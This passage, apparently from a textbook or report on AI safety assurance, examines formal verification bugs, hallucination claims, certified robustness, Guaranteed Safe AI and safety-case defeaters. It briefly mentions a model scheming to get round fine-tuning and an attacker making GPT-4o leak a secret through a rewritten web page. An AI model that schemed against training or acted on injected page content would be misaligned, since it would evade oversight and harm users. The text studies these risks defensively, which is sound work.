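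The developers did not accept that this was a bug. They had known that the specification left out repeated requests, and did not think these were covered by the property they claimed, linearizability, which roughly means that the group of servers behaves like a single server. They added a comment to the code to make the limit clear. Fonseca and colleagues replied that most applications expect such a system to carry out each request exactly once. Whichever side is right about the definition, a programmer who relied on the proof to prevent double payments would have been mistaken.

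The other specification bug was in a test program for Chapar, in which one user uploads a photo and then a post about it. The program was supposed to check that anyone who could see the post could also see the photo. Instead, it checked whether the post existed, at a point it could reach only if the post existed, so the check could never fail. The rule for PocketFlow's document agent could never fail either, because it applied to an empty list.

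CompCert's specification error was in the proof's description of the PowerPC processor, which omitted the limit on a number in one instruction. That number has 16 bits and can go no lower than −32,768. CompCert produced the instruction with −44,432 and still met its specification. The assembler, the next program in the chain, rejected the instruction, so the mistake did not lead to a wrong program.

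Fonseca and colleagues suggest looking for weak specifications by breaking the program. Their tool makes random changes, such as disabling a statement, and checks whether the program still passes verification. If it does, the specification may not cover whatever the change removed. The tool rediscovered the repeated-request problem, although in one part of IronFleet it needed about 8,000 attempts on average.

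### A running system that differs from the one proved

Users run a whole system, including the parts that no proof covers. All six of the bugs that made CompCert produce wrong programs were in its unverified front end, which reads the C code and prepares it for the verified part. One of them affected this function:

```
int bar (unsigned x) {
  return -1 <= (1 && x);
}
```

The expression `1 && x` is always 0 or 1, and −1 is less than either, so the function should return 1 (true). When compiled with CompCert, it returned 0. A programmer who read that CompCert was "a verified compiler" might not have known such a mistake was possible.

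An attacker could exploit Verdi's unverified shim layer, which used spaces and line breaks to separate commands but did not check whether a client had put these characters inside a command. Much as in a prompt injection, a client could hide a second command in what looked like the name of a piece of data, and the server would carry out both. The proof covered how the servers agreed on a list of commands, but not how the shim layer turned a client's message into commands.

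Verified code can also fail for reasons its proof doesn't cover. One of Verdi's verified functions builds a list of updates for a server that has fallen behind. If the server had missed more than 500,000 requests, the function ran out of memory and crashed the program. The function's logic was correct, but the proof did not include its memory use.

Verification tools sometimes report success when no proof exists. IronFleet's developers used a tool called NuBuild to run the proof checker and read its output. If the prover, the program that does the reasoning, crashed, the checker printed an error count and then a second message about the crash. NuBuild read only the first message, which reported no errors, and approved the program. It would have approved any program this way, even one containing a plainly false statement. Such a crash could easily happen because the developers had packaged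 the prover with incompatible libraries. Fonseca and colleagues recommend occasionally giving the tools a program containing a false statement to make sure they reject it.

A recent dispute about cryptographic software shows how much the meaning of "verified" depends on which code it covers. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) described 13 vulnerabilities in two libraries from Cryspen, a company that promotes its software as formally verified. Nine were in unverified code. One was a mistake about the order in which processors store bytes, and it stopped some users of the messaging app Signal from decrypting messages.

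Cryspen answered that "no bugs have been found in the verified code", according to *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code* (2026) by Symbolic Software, where Kobeissi works. The statement is consistent with the nine vulnerabilities in unverified code, but it would not have helped a Signal user whose messages failed to open. Symbolic Software also disputes the statement. Its *The Verification Facade* (2026) reports that by April its count had risen to 16 vulnerabilities in six projects, including wrong specifications, false proofs and unsound axioms (starting assumptions from which someone could prove a falsehood).

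Cryspen gives its side in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, which acknowledges several bugs over nine years of use in HACL*, an older verified library with about 135,000 lines of generated code. That is a good record for so much cryptographic code, but it would be false to claim that verification had eliminated bugs from the library.

### What the proofs prevented

Fonseca and colleagues also found strong evidence that verification works. They spent more than eight months looking specifically for bugs in the protocols and found none. They then examined a year of bug reports from four similar but unverified systems. Of the 555 bugs reported, 12 were in the protocols, with at least one in each system. They warn against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems are much larger and have many more users to report problems.

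CompCert's middle end, the part of a compiler that rewrites a program to make it run faster, is verified. Yang and colleagues found no bugs in it, but they found bugs in the middle end of every other compiler they tested. By early 2011, the version of CompCert then under development was the only compiler they had tested in which their testing tool, Csmith, could not find any wrong output, despite about six years of processor time spent trying.

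Here too, finding no bugs in the verified cores could not by itself show that there are none. But the proofs give an independent reason to expect that result, and the bugs that did appear were in places the proofs did not cover. If verification had made no difference, the researchers should have found some bugs in the verified cores too, as they did in the same parts of ordinary systems.

Fonseca and colleagues explain that a proof helps so much because a programmer's mistake in the verified part of a program survives only if the specification or the proof checker also has a fault that hides it. Unverified code can fail because of the programmer's mistake alone.

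The studies also suggest where to look for the remaining bugs. The 16 bugs were in the specifications, the shim layers and the smaller tools around the proof checker, even though the operating system and the checker itself make up most of a distributed system's trusted base. The parts with bugs usually amount to a few hundred lines of code, so developers can test them thoroughly. The researchers' tests detected 13 of the 16 bugs. IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified parts, had no shim-layer bugs.

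The exact proportions come from only three prototypes and 16 bugs, so they may not apply to other software. Still, the pattern supports the claim that, in the code it covers, verification can remove nearly all the faults its specification describes. It does not support calling a system "bug-free", since four systems that used sound methods still had bugs.

### Failures that move to another class

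A control can completely remove one class of failures and leave the user no better off. Suppose a company uses a language model to copy details from invoices into its payment software. Constrained decoding forces the model to give every invoice a due date in the form year-month-day. One invoice says only "payable on receipt". The model might produce this:

```
{"supplier": "Hartley Ltd", "due_date": "2026-12-31"}
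```

The answer fits the format, but the date is false. Without the constraint, the model might have written "no due date given", the payment software would have rejected it, and someone would have looked at the invoice. The constraint ruled out that honest answer, so a failure the software would have caught became one it could not detect. The company could reduce this problem by letting the model leave the field empty, although the model could still fill in a wrong date.

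Arbuzov and colleagues divide their collection of 28 results by the kind of evidence behind them:

| Kind of result | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Zero by construction | 7 | A constrained decoder produces no invalid JSON |
| Measured reduction of 80 to 100 per cent | About 14 | Calculation errors in school maths problems fell from 30 per cent of failures to none |
| Measured reduction of 60 to 80 per cent | About 7 | A method for reviewing a model's answers cut toxic output by 79 per cent |

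Even the claims in the first row need qualification. The row includes a proof checker that, if it works correctly, rejects every invalid mathematical proof. But a model that produces an invalid proof has still failed, and the user is left without a proof. The row also includes a syntax check for computer programs with a reported error rate of 0.01 per cent, which is very low but should be exactly zero if the check rules out errors by construction.

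The maths example shows which errors remain after a successful control. The model wrote a short program for a computer to run instead of doing the arithmetic itself. Calculation errors disappeared, but the answer was still wrong when the program set out the wrong calculation, even though the computer ran it correctly. Of the remaining failures, 62 per cent were mistakes in reasoning and 36 per cent were misunderstandings of the question.

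Arbuzov and colleagues call this change in the mix of errors a class shift. It does not show that the control caused new errors. Suppose a model makes 100 mistakes, 30 of them in calculation. If the control removes those 30 and changes nothing else, the other 70 mistakes go from 70 to 100 per cent of the total. The invoice is different, because the control helped to create the false date. To distinguish the two cases, a developer has to compare the number of each kind of error before and after adding the control, since percentages of the remaining failures can mislead.

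There seem to be some errors that none of the controls in the collection can prevent. Arbuzov and colleagues compared the controls with a published list of 17 kinds of language model error and found that they addressed 13. The other four were some unnecessary refusals, misreadings of what the task required, failures to break a problem into suitable parts, and answers that did not match what the user wanted. In each case, the model chooses the wrong thing to do, so a tool that helps it carry out its choice makes little difference. A developer who eliminates format errors or arithmetic errors should therefore also report how often the final answers are wrong.

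### A zero measured on 37 questions

In *100% Elimination of Hallucinations on RAGTruth for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo*, Wood and Forbes (2024), two employees of a company called Acurai, report that the company's method removed every hallucination from a set of answers. They argue that language models hallucinate when they confuse two things with similar names. In one of their examples, a model reported facts about calcium as facts about magnesium. Their method splits a question about both metals into separate questions, rewrites the source passages as simple statements, and gives the model only the statements about the relevant metal.

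Their test material came from *RAGTruth*, a public dataset. To build it, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) asked six language models to answer questions, summarise news and describe businesses, using only the source material supplied. People then marked every part of the nearly 18,000 responses that the source did not support. They distinguished *conflicts*, which contradict or distort the source, from *baseless information*, which adds something not in it. Either could be evident or subtle.

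Wood and Forbes tested their method on 37 cases in which GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4 had produced a conflict. They ran the rewritten questions through the same models, compared the new answers with the passages and found no deviations.

The method succeeded on all 37 questions, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 91 to 100 per cent for the success rate. The result is therefore compatible with a method that fails on one question in 11. A method that failed on one in 20 would still have about a 15 per cent chance of a perfect score. Wood and Forbes report this interval and say they expect the method to eliminate between 91 and 100 per cent of hallucinations under the same conditions, which is a much weaker claim than "100% elimination".

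The words "on RAGTruth" in the title suggest the whole dataset, or at least all of the two models' mistakes in it. Niu and colleagues counted 807 responses with hallucinations from these two models, 123 of them answers to questions and the rest summaries and business descriptions. The 37 cases are less than 5 per cent of that total. They also exclude cases that the annotators had marked only as baseless information, which Niu and colleagues found to be much more common than conflict, especially in answers to questions.

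Choosing only questions the models had got wrong creates two further problems. Language models can give different answers to the same question, so some of the errors might have disappeared if Wood and Forbes had asked the same questions again. They do not report trying this. The test also cannot show whether rewriting introduces mistakes into previously correct answers.

The result also depends on who looks for errors and how carefully. Wood and Forbes judged the answers themselves, though they published them so that others could check. They set aside the dataset's own labels because they had found mistakes in them. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) supports their caution. It reports that when people relabelled 408 RAGTruth examples, the number of marked hallucinations rose from 86 to 865.

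The paper's sample answer shows how a result of zero errors can depend on how a hallucination is defined. The question is about the benefits of ice for the neck, and the source is a web page that recommends resting an ice cube at the base of the skull. The rewritten answer states that this "can also help to cure common colds". Wood and Forbes define a hallucination as any departure from the source, and the web page lists curing colds among the potential benefits, so they record no errors. Under this definition, an answer that repeats a false claim from its source counts as a success.

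Even by that definition, the score is open to dispute. The web page introduces the benefits with "It has been said", while the answer states that the technique has "been found" to reduce symptoms of thyroid problems. Niu and colleagues define a subtle conflict as a change that alters the intended meaning, for instance by using a term with different implications. Presenting hearsay as a finding arguably does that. GPT-4's original answer was closer to the source, saying only that the benefits were "suggested". The annotators had marked that answer wrong because it placed the ice at the base of the neck instead of the base of the skull.

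Wood and Forbes acknowledge several other limits. They gave the models only three passages for each question, nearly all relevant, whereas many current systems supply hundreds. They tested models from one company, and they say the method applies only to systems that supply factually correct passages. Their evidence supports a claim like this: "In 37 cases where GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4 had contradicted or distorted its source, the method's developers found no departures from the source after rewriting the question and passages." The results of this small test are promising enough to justify a larger one.

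### Rewriting "this control eliminates data leaks"

Suppose the developer of the shopping assistant writes that the ordering tool's list of approved addresses "eliminates data leaks". The claim is false, but the developer can revise it into one that is both strong and true.

A claim that the address list rules out "data leaks" would be too broad, because an access key could also leave through a reply to the user or through the logs, and the list controls neither. The developer should therefore limit the claim to the ordering tool. The claim doesn't need to mention the access key, because the tool's check ignores what a message contains. The revised claim is "the ordering tool cannot send anything to an address that is not on the list".

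The developer has to specify which addresses the tool should check. If it checks only the address the model supplies, the shop's server could redirect it to a different address, and the tool might send the order there. The rule should therefore cover every address the tool contacts.

The claim should state the assumptions the list depends on, including that the tool doesn't look up any other site's name and that only the developer can change the list.

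The proof applies to a particular version of the code, so the developer should name that version in the claim and state that the servers run it. The developer can check this each time the assistant starts.

**Other routes.** The claim should also name the routes that the list leaves open, such as replies to the user and the logs.

The result of the 10,000 test tasks belongs in a separate sentence, with its statistical limit, so that readers don't mistake it for part of the proof.

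The finished claim reads:

> In version 3.2 of the assistant, the ordering tool can send data only to the shop's ordering address, whatever the product pages or the model's output contain. This holds as long as the servers run the code covered by our proof, every connection and name lookup the tool makes goes through its address check, and only we can change the list of allowed addresses. The guarantee does not cover replies to the user, the logs, or what the shop does with the data it receives. No reply leaked the user's access key in 10,000 test tasks. This supports a leak rate below 3 in 10,000 for tasks from the same source, but not for pages an attacker designs after studying the assistant.

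The statement "this control reduces the risk of data leaks", which a cautious developer might prefer, is also true, but it would be just as true of a filter that catches half of all attempts. It omits that no wording on a product page can make the ordering tool send data to a thief's address, as long as the stated conditions hold.

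## Can a model's behaviour or its effects on the world be guaranteed?

The proof about the ordering tool assumes nothing about what the model writes, so it holds even if an attacker manipulates the model. For the same reason, it can't show that the model will order the right product, or that the product won't hurt the person who receives it. To guarantee the right order, engineers would have to prove something about the model itself. To guarantee that the product won't hurt the recipient, they would need a mathematical description of the part of the world where the harm could happen.

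### Certified robustness

Language models are neural networks, programs that learn from examples instead of following rules someone wrote. Much of the work on proving properties of neural networks concerns image classifiers, which label pictures. An attacker can usually change the label a classifier gives a picture by altering the picture too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers proposed many defences, and stronger attacks later broke most of them. A *certified* defence comes with a proof that no change below a certain size can alter the label.

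Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, analysed one such defence. The defender adds random noise to many copies of a picture, asks the network to label each copy, and returns the most common label. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, on a scale where a pixel's brightness runs from 0 to 1. Suppose the network gives noisy copies the top label with probability at least *p*₁, and any other label with probability at most *p*₂. The answer then stays the same for every change to the picture smaller than:

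*R* = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(*p*₁) − Φ⁻¹(*p*₂)]

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations. For example, 97.7 per cent becomes 2, and 2.3 per cent becomes −2. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each pixel.

For example, suppose σ is 0.5 and the network labels noisy copies of a photograph "dog" 97.7 per cent of the time. *R* is then 0.25 × (2 + 2) = 1, so any change smaller than 1 leaves the answer as "dog". A change of size 1 could turn one pixel from black to white, or alter 1,000 pixels by about 8 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

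The proof finds the worst network that fits the known probabilities. An attacker who alters the picture shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. This does the most damage if the boundary between "dog" and the other labels is flat and perpendicular to the shift. A change of size *d* then leaves a share Φ(2 − *d*/0.5) of the copies labelled "dog", where Φ converts a position on the bell curve back into a probability. The share is 79 per cent at a size of 0.6 and falls to 50 per cent at a size of 1, where "dog" is no longer certain to be the most common label.

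Nobody can calculate these probabilities exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated them from 100,000 noisy copies of each picture, with 99.9 per cent confidence. The certificate therefore combines a theorem with a statistical test. An attacker can undermine an ordinary safety test by choosing unusual inputs, but not this test, because the defender generates the noise at random.

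On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs with 1,000 labels, the method gave the right label with a certified radius of at least 0.5 for 49 per cent of the pictures. The share fell to 37 per cent for a radius of 1 and 12 per cent for a radius of 3. Protection against larger changes also made the classifier less accurate on unaltered pictures. The version that did best at a radius of 3 labelled 44 per cent of them correctly, compared with 67 per cent for the version that did best at 0.5.

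A certificate of this kind shows that an answer is stable, not that it is right. If a classifier mistakes a tumour for healthy tissue, the certificate may prove that it will make the same mistake on every similar scan. An attacker may also be able to make larger changes than the certificate covers. Rahman and Kim got GPT-4o to leak a secret by rewriting a web page, and a certificate for a few altered characters would not have applied to the new page.

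### How far verification of neural networks has come

Other researchers have tried to verify networks by analysing the calculations inside them. When Cohen and colleagues reviewed this work in 2019, exact methods had not been shown to work on networks with more than about 100,000 activations (the intermediate values a network calculates), and even those networks had to be trained in a way that limited what they could learn. Randomized smoothing could handle larger networks because it doesn't analyse their internal calculations. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes later versions of randomized smoothing that cover differently shaped sets of input changes, and a series of negative results about the method.

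Researchers have since adapted the idea to language models. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, cite two methods, SmoothLLM and CluCERT, that certify a model against small changes to its input tokens. They point out that such certificates do not capture meaning. Two plans can differ by one word and have opposite effects, or share hardly any words and have the same effect. BEAVER's bounds go further by covering every response, but each bound applies only to a single prompt and to short responses.

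None of these results shows that a language model will do what its user wants on every input. Faster verification software would not be enough, because nobody has specified "what the user wants" in a form that software could check.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes a way to guarantee an AI system's effects without proving anything about the network inside it. The method has three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. For the world the model describes, a *verifier* then produces either a proof that the system meets the specification or a bound on the probability that it fails to.

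Suppose a self-driving car approaches a pedestrian who is standing 6 metres from its lane. The specification is that the car never hits anyone. The world model allows the pedestrian to walk or run in any direction at up to 3 metres a second, so the pedestrian needs at least 2 seconds to reach the lane. The verifier approves the car's plan only if there is a proof that the car will have stopped or passed by then. The proof covers any movement up to that speed, so it doesn't require a prediction of what the pedestrian will do. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people this way because they doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both understandable and highly accurate.

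They allow each part to be weak or strong, and rank the options by how much safety each would provide if it worked:

| Part | Lowest level | An intermediate level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0 to 5) | None, with assumptions left implicit in the training data | Models of cause and effect that human experts have fully checked (3) | None needed, because the specification must hold in every possible world |
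| Specification (0 to 7) | None | Hand-written rules for a few properties that are fairly easy to formalise (3) | Everything people might want, in all contexts |
| Verifier (0 to 10) | No numerical guarantee | Software that searches for inputs that cause failures (4) | A sound bound on the chance of failure, with a proof short enough for people to check |

A strong guarantee needs a verifier at level 8 or above. At level 8, the verifier can stop after a limited time and calculate how much it has left unchecked. At level 9, it produces an upper limit on the probability of failure, which may be zero. Engineers can use different levels for different parts of one system, for example by modelling a car's sensors more rigorously than the behaviour of other drivers.

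The guarantee is only as good as the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues require it to cover every future effect that matters to the specification, which is as demanding as the claim that the shopping assistant has no other route for leaking the key. They also show how errors in the model weaken the result. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan with a proof of safety for *n* steps will be safe in reality with probability at least:

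(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is 0.1 per cent, this comes to about 90 per cent for 100 steps but only 37 per cent for 1,000, even if the proof is flawless.

### The claim that proof is the only way

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), two members of the group, had already taken a stronger position in *Provably safe systems*. They argue that mathematical proof is the only way to guarantee control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of work. They want computer chips to run a program only if it has a proof of safety, and DNA synthesis machines and drones to operate only with such a proof.

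An AI would write the program along with its proof, and a simple checker would accept or reject the proof, so people would not have to find or even understand these proofs themselves. One existing checker has only about 300 lines of code. People could use the program without trusting the AI, because no AI, however intelligent, can prove something false.

Tegmark and Omohundro use Gödel's completeness theorem to argue that AI safety requires proof. According to the theorem, if a statement is true in every situation that a set of axioms allows, it can be proved from those axioms. From this and the fact that computers have a finite number of states, they infer that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and that a powerful AI may well find that way.

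The inference holds for a computer that the axioms describe completely. If the description leaves something out, the lack of a proof shows only that the property fails in some situation the description allows, and that situation may never occur. For example, if the car's world model put no limit on a pedestrian's speed, nobody could prove the car safe, even though no pedestrian runs at 100 metres a second. Engineers also can't use the theorem to check whether their axioms are true of the world. It is a reason to want proofs about software, where complete descriptions exist, but it does not show that useful proofs about drones or DNA are available.

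### Objections about the physical world

Critics of both proposals start from the difference between symbols and physical things. Engineers can prove facts about a program because it follows exact rules that they can write down, but nobody has comparable rules for a human body, which has about 36 trillion cells. In 2022, researchers published a simulation of 20 minutes in the life of a single bacterium with a stripped-down genome. To prove by simulation that a new DNA sequence is harmless, researchers would need to model its effects on a whole person over years.

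Defenders reply that a world model has to be correct, but not exact or complete. In the pedestrian example, a limit on speed is enough. For DNA, they suggest a machine that makes only sequences from a list that a safety board has approved. The proof then concerns the machine and its list, so nobody has to simulate a body.

The reply about DNA succeeds by changing the claim to "This machine makes only approved sequences." That is the same kind of design argument as the one for the ordering tool, and engineers could plausibly prove it. But the proof would not show that the approved sequences are safe, or that nobody can join several of them into something dangerous. Tegmark and Omohundro also imagined an AI that would design a molecule only if it was "provably safe for humans", and the objection defeats that claim. It mostly does not apply to the example from Dalrymple and colleagues, because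 they describe a machine that provably cannot make *certain* pathogens.

Guarantees about an AI's effects on the world are more vulnerable when it acts among other complicated systems. A program that sends ordinary requests to other computers might trigger an unknown fault in one of them. To rule this out, the world model would have to describe every computer the program could reach, including its undiscovered bugs. The alternative is a world model so conservative that the program would not be allowed to send anything.

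Dalrymple and colleagues give two general answers to the objection that the world is too complicated to model. The first is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is correct, and a real advantage. The second is that if an AI can plan reliably enough to endanger humanity, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This is less convincing, because an AI planning harm needs to predict the results of only one plan that works, whereas a safety proof has to cover every plan the AI might choose. The AI's knowledge may also be in a form that nobody can check.

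Another objection is that even a perfect set of physical laws is of little use without accurate data about the current state of the world. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote, noting that nobody can tell from physics alone whether a molecule is toxic without facts about human cells. The remedy is again to use ranges. If the car's sensor can misjudge distance by up to half a metre, the verifier should assume that the pedestrian is 5.5 metres away and allow about 1.8 seconds instead of 2.

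This remedy works when engineers know how wrong the sensor can be. It fails if the camera misses the pedestrian or if someone deliberately deceives it. The moderate proposal can include a probability for such errors, but this weakens the guarantee. The strong proposal needs sensors that resist a superintelligent attacker, and Tegmark and Omohundro list provably valid sensors among the unsolved problems.

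Someone must also show that the physical machine matches the one described in the proof. A hidden component or a manufacturing defect could make them differ. Tegmark and Omohundro propose hardware that detects tampering and erases its secret keys, but that hardware then becomes part of what must be trusted. Inspections might make a mismatch unlikely enough for a moderate guarantee, but a guarantee meant to hold against any physically possible attack requires ruling out a mismatch entirely.

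### Objections about precedent and scope

No drone comes with a proof that it cannot hurt anyone, although such a proof would be worth a lot of money. Critics take this as evidence that such proofs are impractical. Engineers formally checked software for NASA's Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021, but they were looking for faults inside the program and did not prove that the rover would land safely.

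Defenders answer that proofs were rare because they took so much expert work, and that AI is removing this obstacle. The proofs about PocketFlow support this answer, since language models wrote them. But the same project also produced a verified specification that restricted nothing, so people still have to check what has been proved. The lack of precedent is a good reason to doubt that guarantees about complex physical systems will arrive soon, but a much weaker reason to doubt guarantees about software, where engineers have been producing them for years.

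Critics also argue that nobody can reason mathematically about the billions of numbers inside a large language model. This objection does not apply to the moderate proposal, which checks the model's output and treats the network as a black box. It does count against part of the strong proposal. Tegmark and Omohundro expect the most powerful systems to consist of ordinary verified code, which AI tools would produce from whatever a neural network had learned. In 2023 these tools were still a research goal.

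A related complaint is that advocates use aircraft controllers and other well-understood machinery to argue that guarantees are feasible, but use AI systems that talk to people and act freely in the world to argue that guarantees are necessary. Some defenders say that the approach suits electricity grids and supply chains, and concede that it does not suit chatbots.

This complaint also applies to the moderate proposal. One example from Dalrymple and colleagues is an AI that translates programs from C to Rust, with a specification that the new program must behave like the old one and contain none of a stated list of security flaws. Engineers can formalise that specification. Another example is a medical AI whose specification is to diagnose diseases precisely and recommend effective treatment. This describes what everyone hopes the system will do, and most of the difficulty is in turning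 it into something a verifier could check.

A system with a guarantee still needs monitoring while it runs, as advocates recommend, because the guarantee depends on the world model. If the car detects someone on a scooter moving at 8 metres a second, its assumption about speed is false, and it should switch to a more cautious backup plan. Critics ask why monitoring is needed if there is a guarantee, but their criticism applies only to claims of an unconditional guarantee. Monitoring doesn't remove all the risk, because the car may detect the scooter too late.

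### Probabilistic contracts between layers

Bensalem and colleagues accept from the start that an agent built on a language model will sometimes fail, and try to calculate how often. In their example, a caregiver tells a robot in a care home to visit three rooms, bring water to residents who need it, and not disturb anyone during rest periods. Three layers of checks use information that arrives at different times:

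- The *user layer* checks the plan before the robot looks at its surroundings. It rejects a route that would take the robot's cameras through a bathroom.
- The *operational layer* uses the sensors to decide whether conditions are ones in which the robot has approval to act. It blocks the visit to a room where a clinical procedure is under way.
- The *functional layer* controls the robot as it moves. It stops the robot when a resident steps into the corridor, and limits the force of its arm.

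Each layer has a contract, which consists of an assumption and a guarantee that holds with some probability. One layer's guarantee provides the next layer's assumption. Bensalem and colleagues argue that an agent needs at least three stages of checking, because a check cannot use information that does not exist when it runs.

To find the probability that all three guarantees hold, multiply the probability for the first layer by the probability for the second when the first has held, and then by the probability for the third when both have held. With the paper's illustrative figures, the result is:

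0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96 = 0.857

This calculation is valid even if the layers do not fail independently. So is adding up their failure rates, as the developer did for the shopping assistant's leak routes. Adding overall rates of 5, 10 and 8 per cent shows that the robot fails in at most 23 per cent of tasks, so it is safe in at least 77 per cent.

The paper also gives a formula meant to raise this minimum, which adds back the probability that each pair of layers fails together. If each of the three pairs has a 2 per cent chance of failing together, the formula gives 83 per cent. But this result is a maximum, because when all three layers fail in the same task, the sum of their failure probabilities counts the task three times and the correction removes it three times, so the task is counted as safe. The paper's own exact calculation from the same figures gives 82.6 per cent. (The 85.7 per cent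 above comes from separate estimates that do not fit these figures.) The difference is small here, but a developer who used the formula would certify the robot as safer than it is.

Bensalem and colleagues say that by "guarantee" they mean a bound on a probability, not a deterministic proof. If the robot has an 85.7 per cent chance of meeting all its guarantees in a task, it would break at least one in about 143 of every 1,000 tasks. A proof that a failure cannot happen rules it out in every task, as long as the proof's assumptions hold.

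The probabilities must also come from records of what the agent did, so they have the same limits as other test results, including against attackers. Independence is especially doubtful here because each step depends on earlier ones and several layers may use the same language model. The paper calls its bounds "a principled certification target rather than deployable certificates".

Contracts are still useful for combining controls of different strengths. Suppose the arm's motor is too weak to injure anyone by pressing on them. As long as the robot has the right motor, no plan can make the arm cause that injury, however badly the language model behaves. The 85.7 per cent would still be the rate at which the robot keeps to its other rules, such as staying out of a room where someone is resting. The developer should claim the motor's limit and this rate separately, as with the shopping assistant's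 proof and test results.

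## Challenging a safety case and combining its evidence

A safety case can be wrong even if every claim in it is carefully worded, because a proof may rest on a false assumption and a test may leave out the attack that works. Someone has to look for such mistakes before anyone relies on the case. When a system has both a guarantee and a test result, someone also has to work out how much protection they give together.

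### Two ways to defeat a claim

Assurance 2.0, a method Bloomfield and Rushby proposed in 2020, distinguishes two kinds of defeater. A *rebutting* defeater is evidence that a claim is false. An *undercutting* defeater is a reason to think the evidence does not support the claim, though the claim may still be true.

Suppose the developer of the shopping assistant claims that replies hardly ever leak the user's key. If a customer's key turns up on a stranger's server after a reply, that rebuts the claim, and the developer has to fix the assistant or weaken the claim. If a reviewer discovers that the program checking the 10,000 test replies searched only for exact copies of the key, that undercuts the claim. The replies may all have been clean, but the test could have missed altered copies. In that case, the developer may only need to search the saved replies again.

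Small differences in wording can hide an undercutting defeater. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a report that a system "passed *N* tests". Almost any system will eventually pass *N* tests if the testers ignore the failures. For the usual statistical limit to apply, the report must state that the system passed *N* tests in succession and that the testers saw no other failures. In another of their examples, engineers had thoroughly checked the program that judges whether each test passed, but against an earlier version of the system with slightly different requirements. The check therefore gave no assurance about the requirements that had changed.

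Bloomfield and Rushby consider belief in a safety case justified only when its developers have dealt with every doubt they found and no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion. They call this standard *indefeasibility*. It does not require certainty, because developers can accept a small doubt after examining it, as long as the case records that decision. Developers must answer every other doubt, either by showing that it is mistaken or by changing the system or the argument.

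A developer can look for defeaters by asking a separate team to write a *countercase*, an argument that the top-level claim is false. The countercase needs only one strong defeater to succeed. A team that works entirely alone may raise objections that have little to do with the original argument, so Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that it start from that argument and turn each claim into a possible source of doubt.

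### Tracing a doubt to the top of a frontier AI case

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applied Assurance 2.0 to the template for arguing that a model is unable to help with serious cyberattacks. The paper expanded the template's part about novel attacks, which the York researchers later criticised for having evidence but no argument. In the expanded version, the developer claims that it can detect a new kind of attack and take the model offline within seven days. Three sub-claims support this, one being that monitoring will detect the attack within a day.

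Suppose the developer has rehearsed its emergency procedure successfully. A reviewer objects that the company might not follow the procedure in a real emergency, when switching off the model would cost it money. This undercuts the evidence from the rehearsal. If the reviewer turns out to be right, or nobody can settle the question, the method marks the affected claim "unsupported". (It marks a claim "false" if the defeater directly contradicts it.) The mark then spreads upwards:

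1. Nothing supports the claim that the rehearsal resembles a real emergency.
2. The sub-claim that relied on the rehearsal is therefore unsupported.
3. So is the claim that the developer can take the model offline within seven days.
4. So is the claim that the model poses no risk of novel attacks.
5. So is the top-level claim, that releasing the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk.

The top-level claim needs both halves of the argument, so good results in the tests of conventional hacking are not enough to support it. "Unsupported" means that the developer has not yet shown that the model is safe, not that the model is dangerous.

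Barrett and colleagues also tried to calculate how confident a reader should be in the seven-day claim. For illustration, they assumed that the evidence made the three sub-claims 60, 90 and 80 per cent likely. Multiplying these gives 43 per cent. But the argument also needs a claim linking each piece of evidence to its sub-claim, and another that the three sub-claims are enough to establish the seven-day claim. Including the doubts about these four extra claims lowers the confidence to about 20 per cent.

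Multiplying is correct only if the components are independent. Adding up the doubts does not require independence, for the same reason that the developer could add up the leak rates for the assistant's routes. In this example the doubts add up to more than 100 per cent, so the method gives a minimum confidence of zero.

To be 95 per cent confident in the seven-day claim, a reader would need the same high confidence *p* in each of the seven components:

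*p*⁷ = 0.95, so *p* ≈ 0.993

Barrett and colleagues expect 99.3 per cent to be extremely hard to reach for claims about future events and human behaviour, and a whole safety case has many more than seven components.

It is also unclear where the starting figures should come from. Barrett and colleagues asked 50 copies of GPT-4o mini to estimate how likely each of the template's eight defeaters was to hold. The copies saw a summary of one another's answers and could revise their own for up to five rounds. They put seven of the defeaters at between 62 and 73 per cent, and the other, that a model might scheme to get round fine-tuning, at 19 per cent. The figures changed little when the researchers repeated the exercise ten times, but copies of one model can easily share a mistake. On a selected set of forecasting questions, the method's probabilities matched outcomes better than those of the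 forecasting site Metaculus, but this is weak evidence that the method can estimate how likely a company is to follow its emergency plan.

Other researchers have found such calculations unreliable. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, Graydon and Holloway examined 12 ways of calculating confidence in a safety case and got implausible results from all of them by altering the inventors' examples. A NASA report found little evidence that any proposed method would give trustworthy results in practice.

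The arithmetic can still show where more work would help. In the seven-day example, raising the 60 per cent figure to 90 would increase the total from 20 to 30 per cent, while raising the 90 per cent figure to 100 would increase it only to about 22 per cent. A developer can use this comparison to choose what to investigate next, even without trusting the total.

One doubt in the example, that monitoring may not detect a novel attack in time, is hard to treat in either way. Accepting it as a residual doubt requires someone to judge how likely and how harmful late detection would be, but the case relies on monitoring precisely because nobody can describe these attacks in advance. Barrett and colleagues suggest that developers might instead argue that society or the affected systems could withstand an unexpected attack, which would need its own evidence.

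### What a defeater card records

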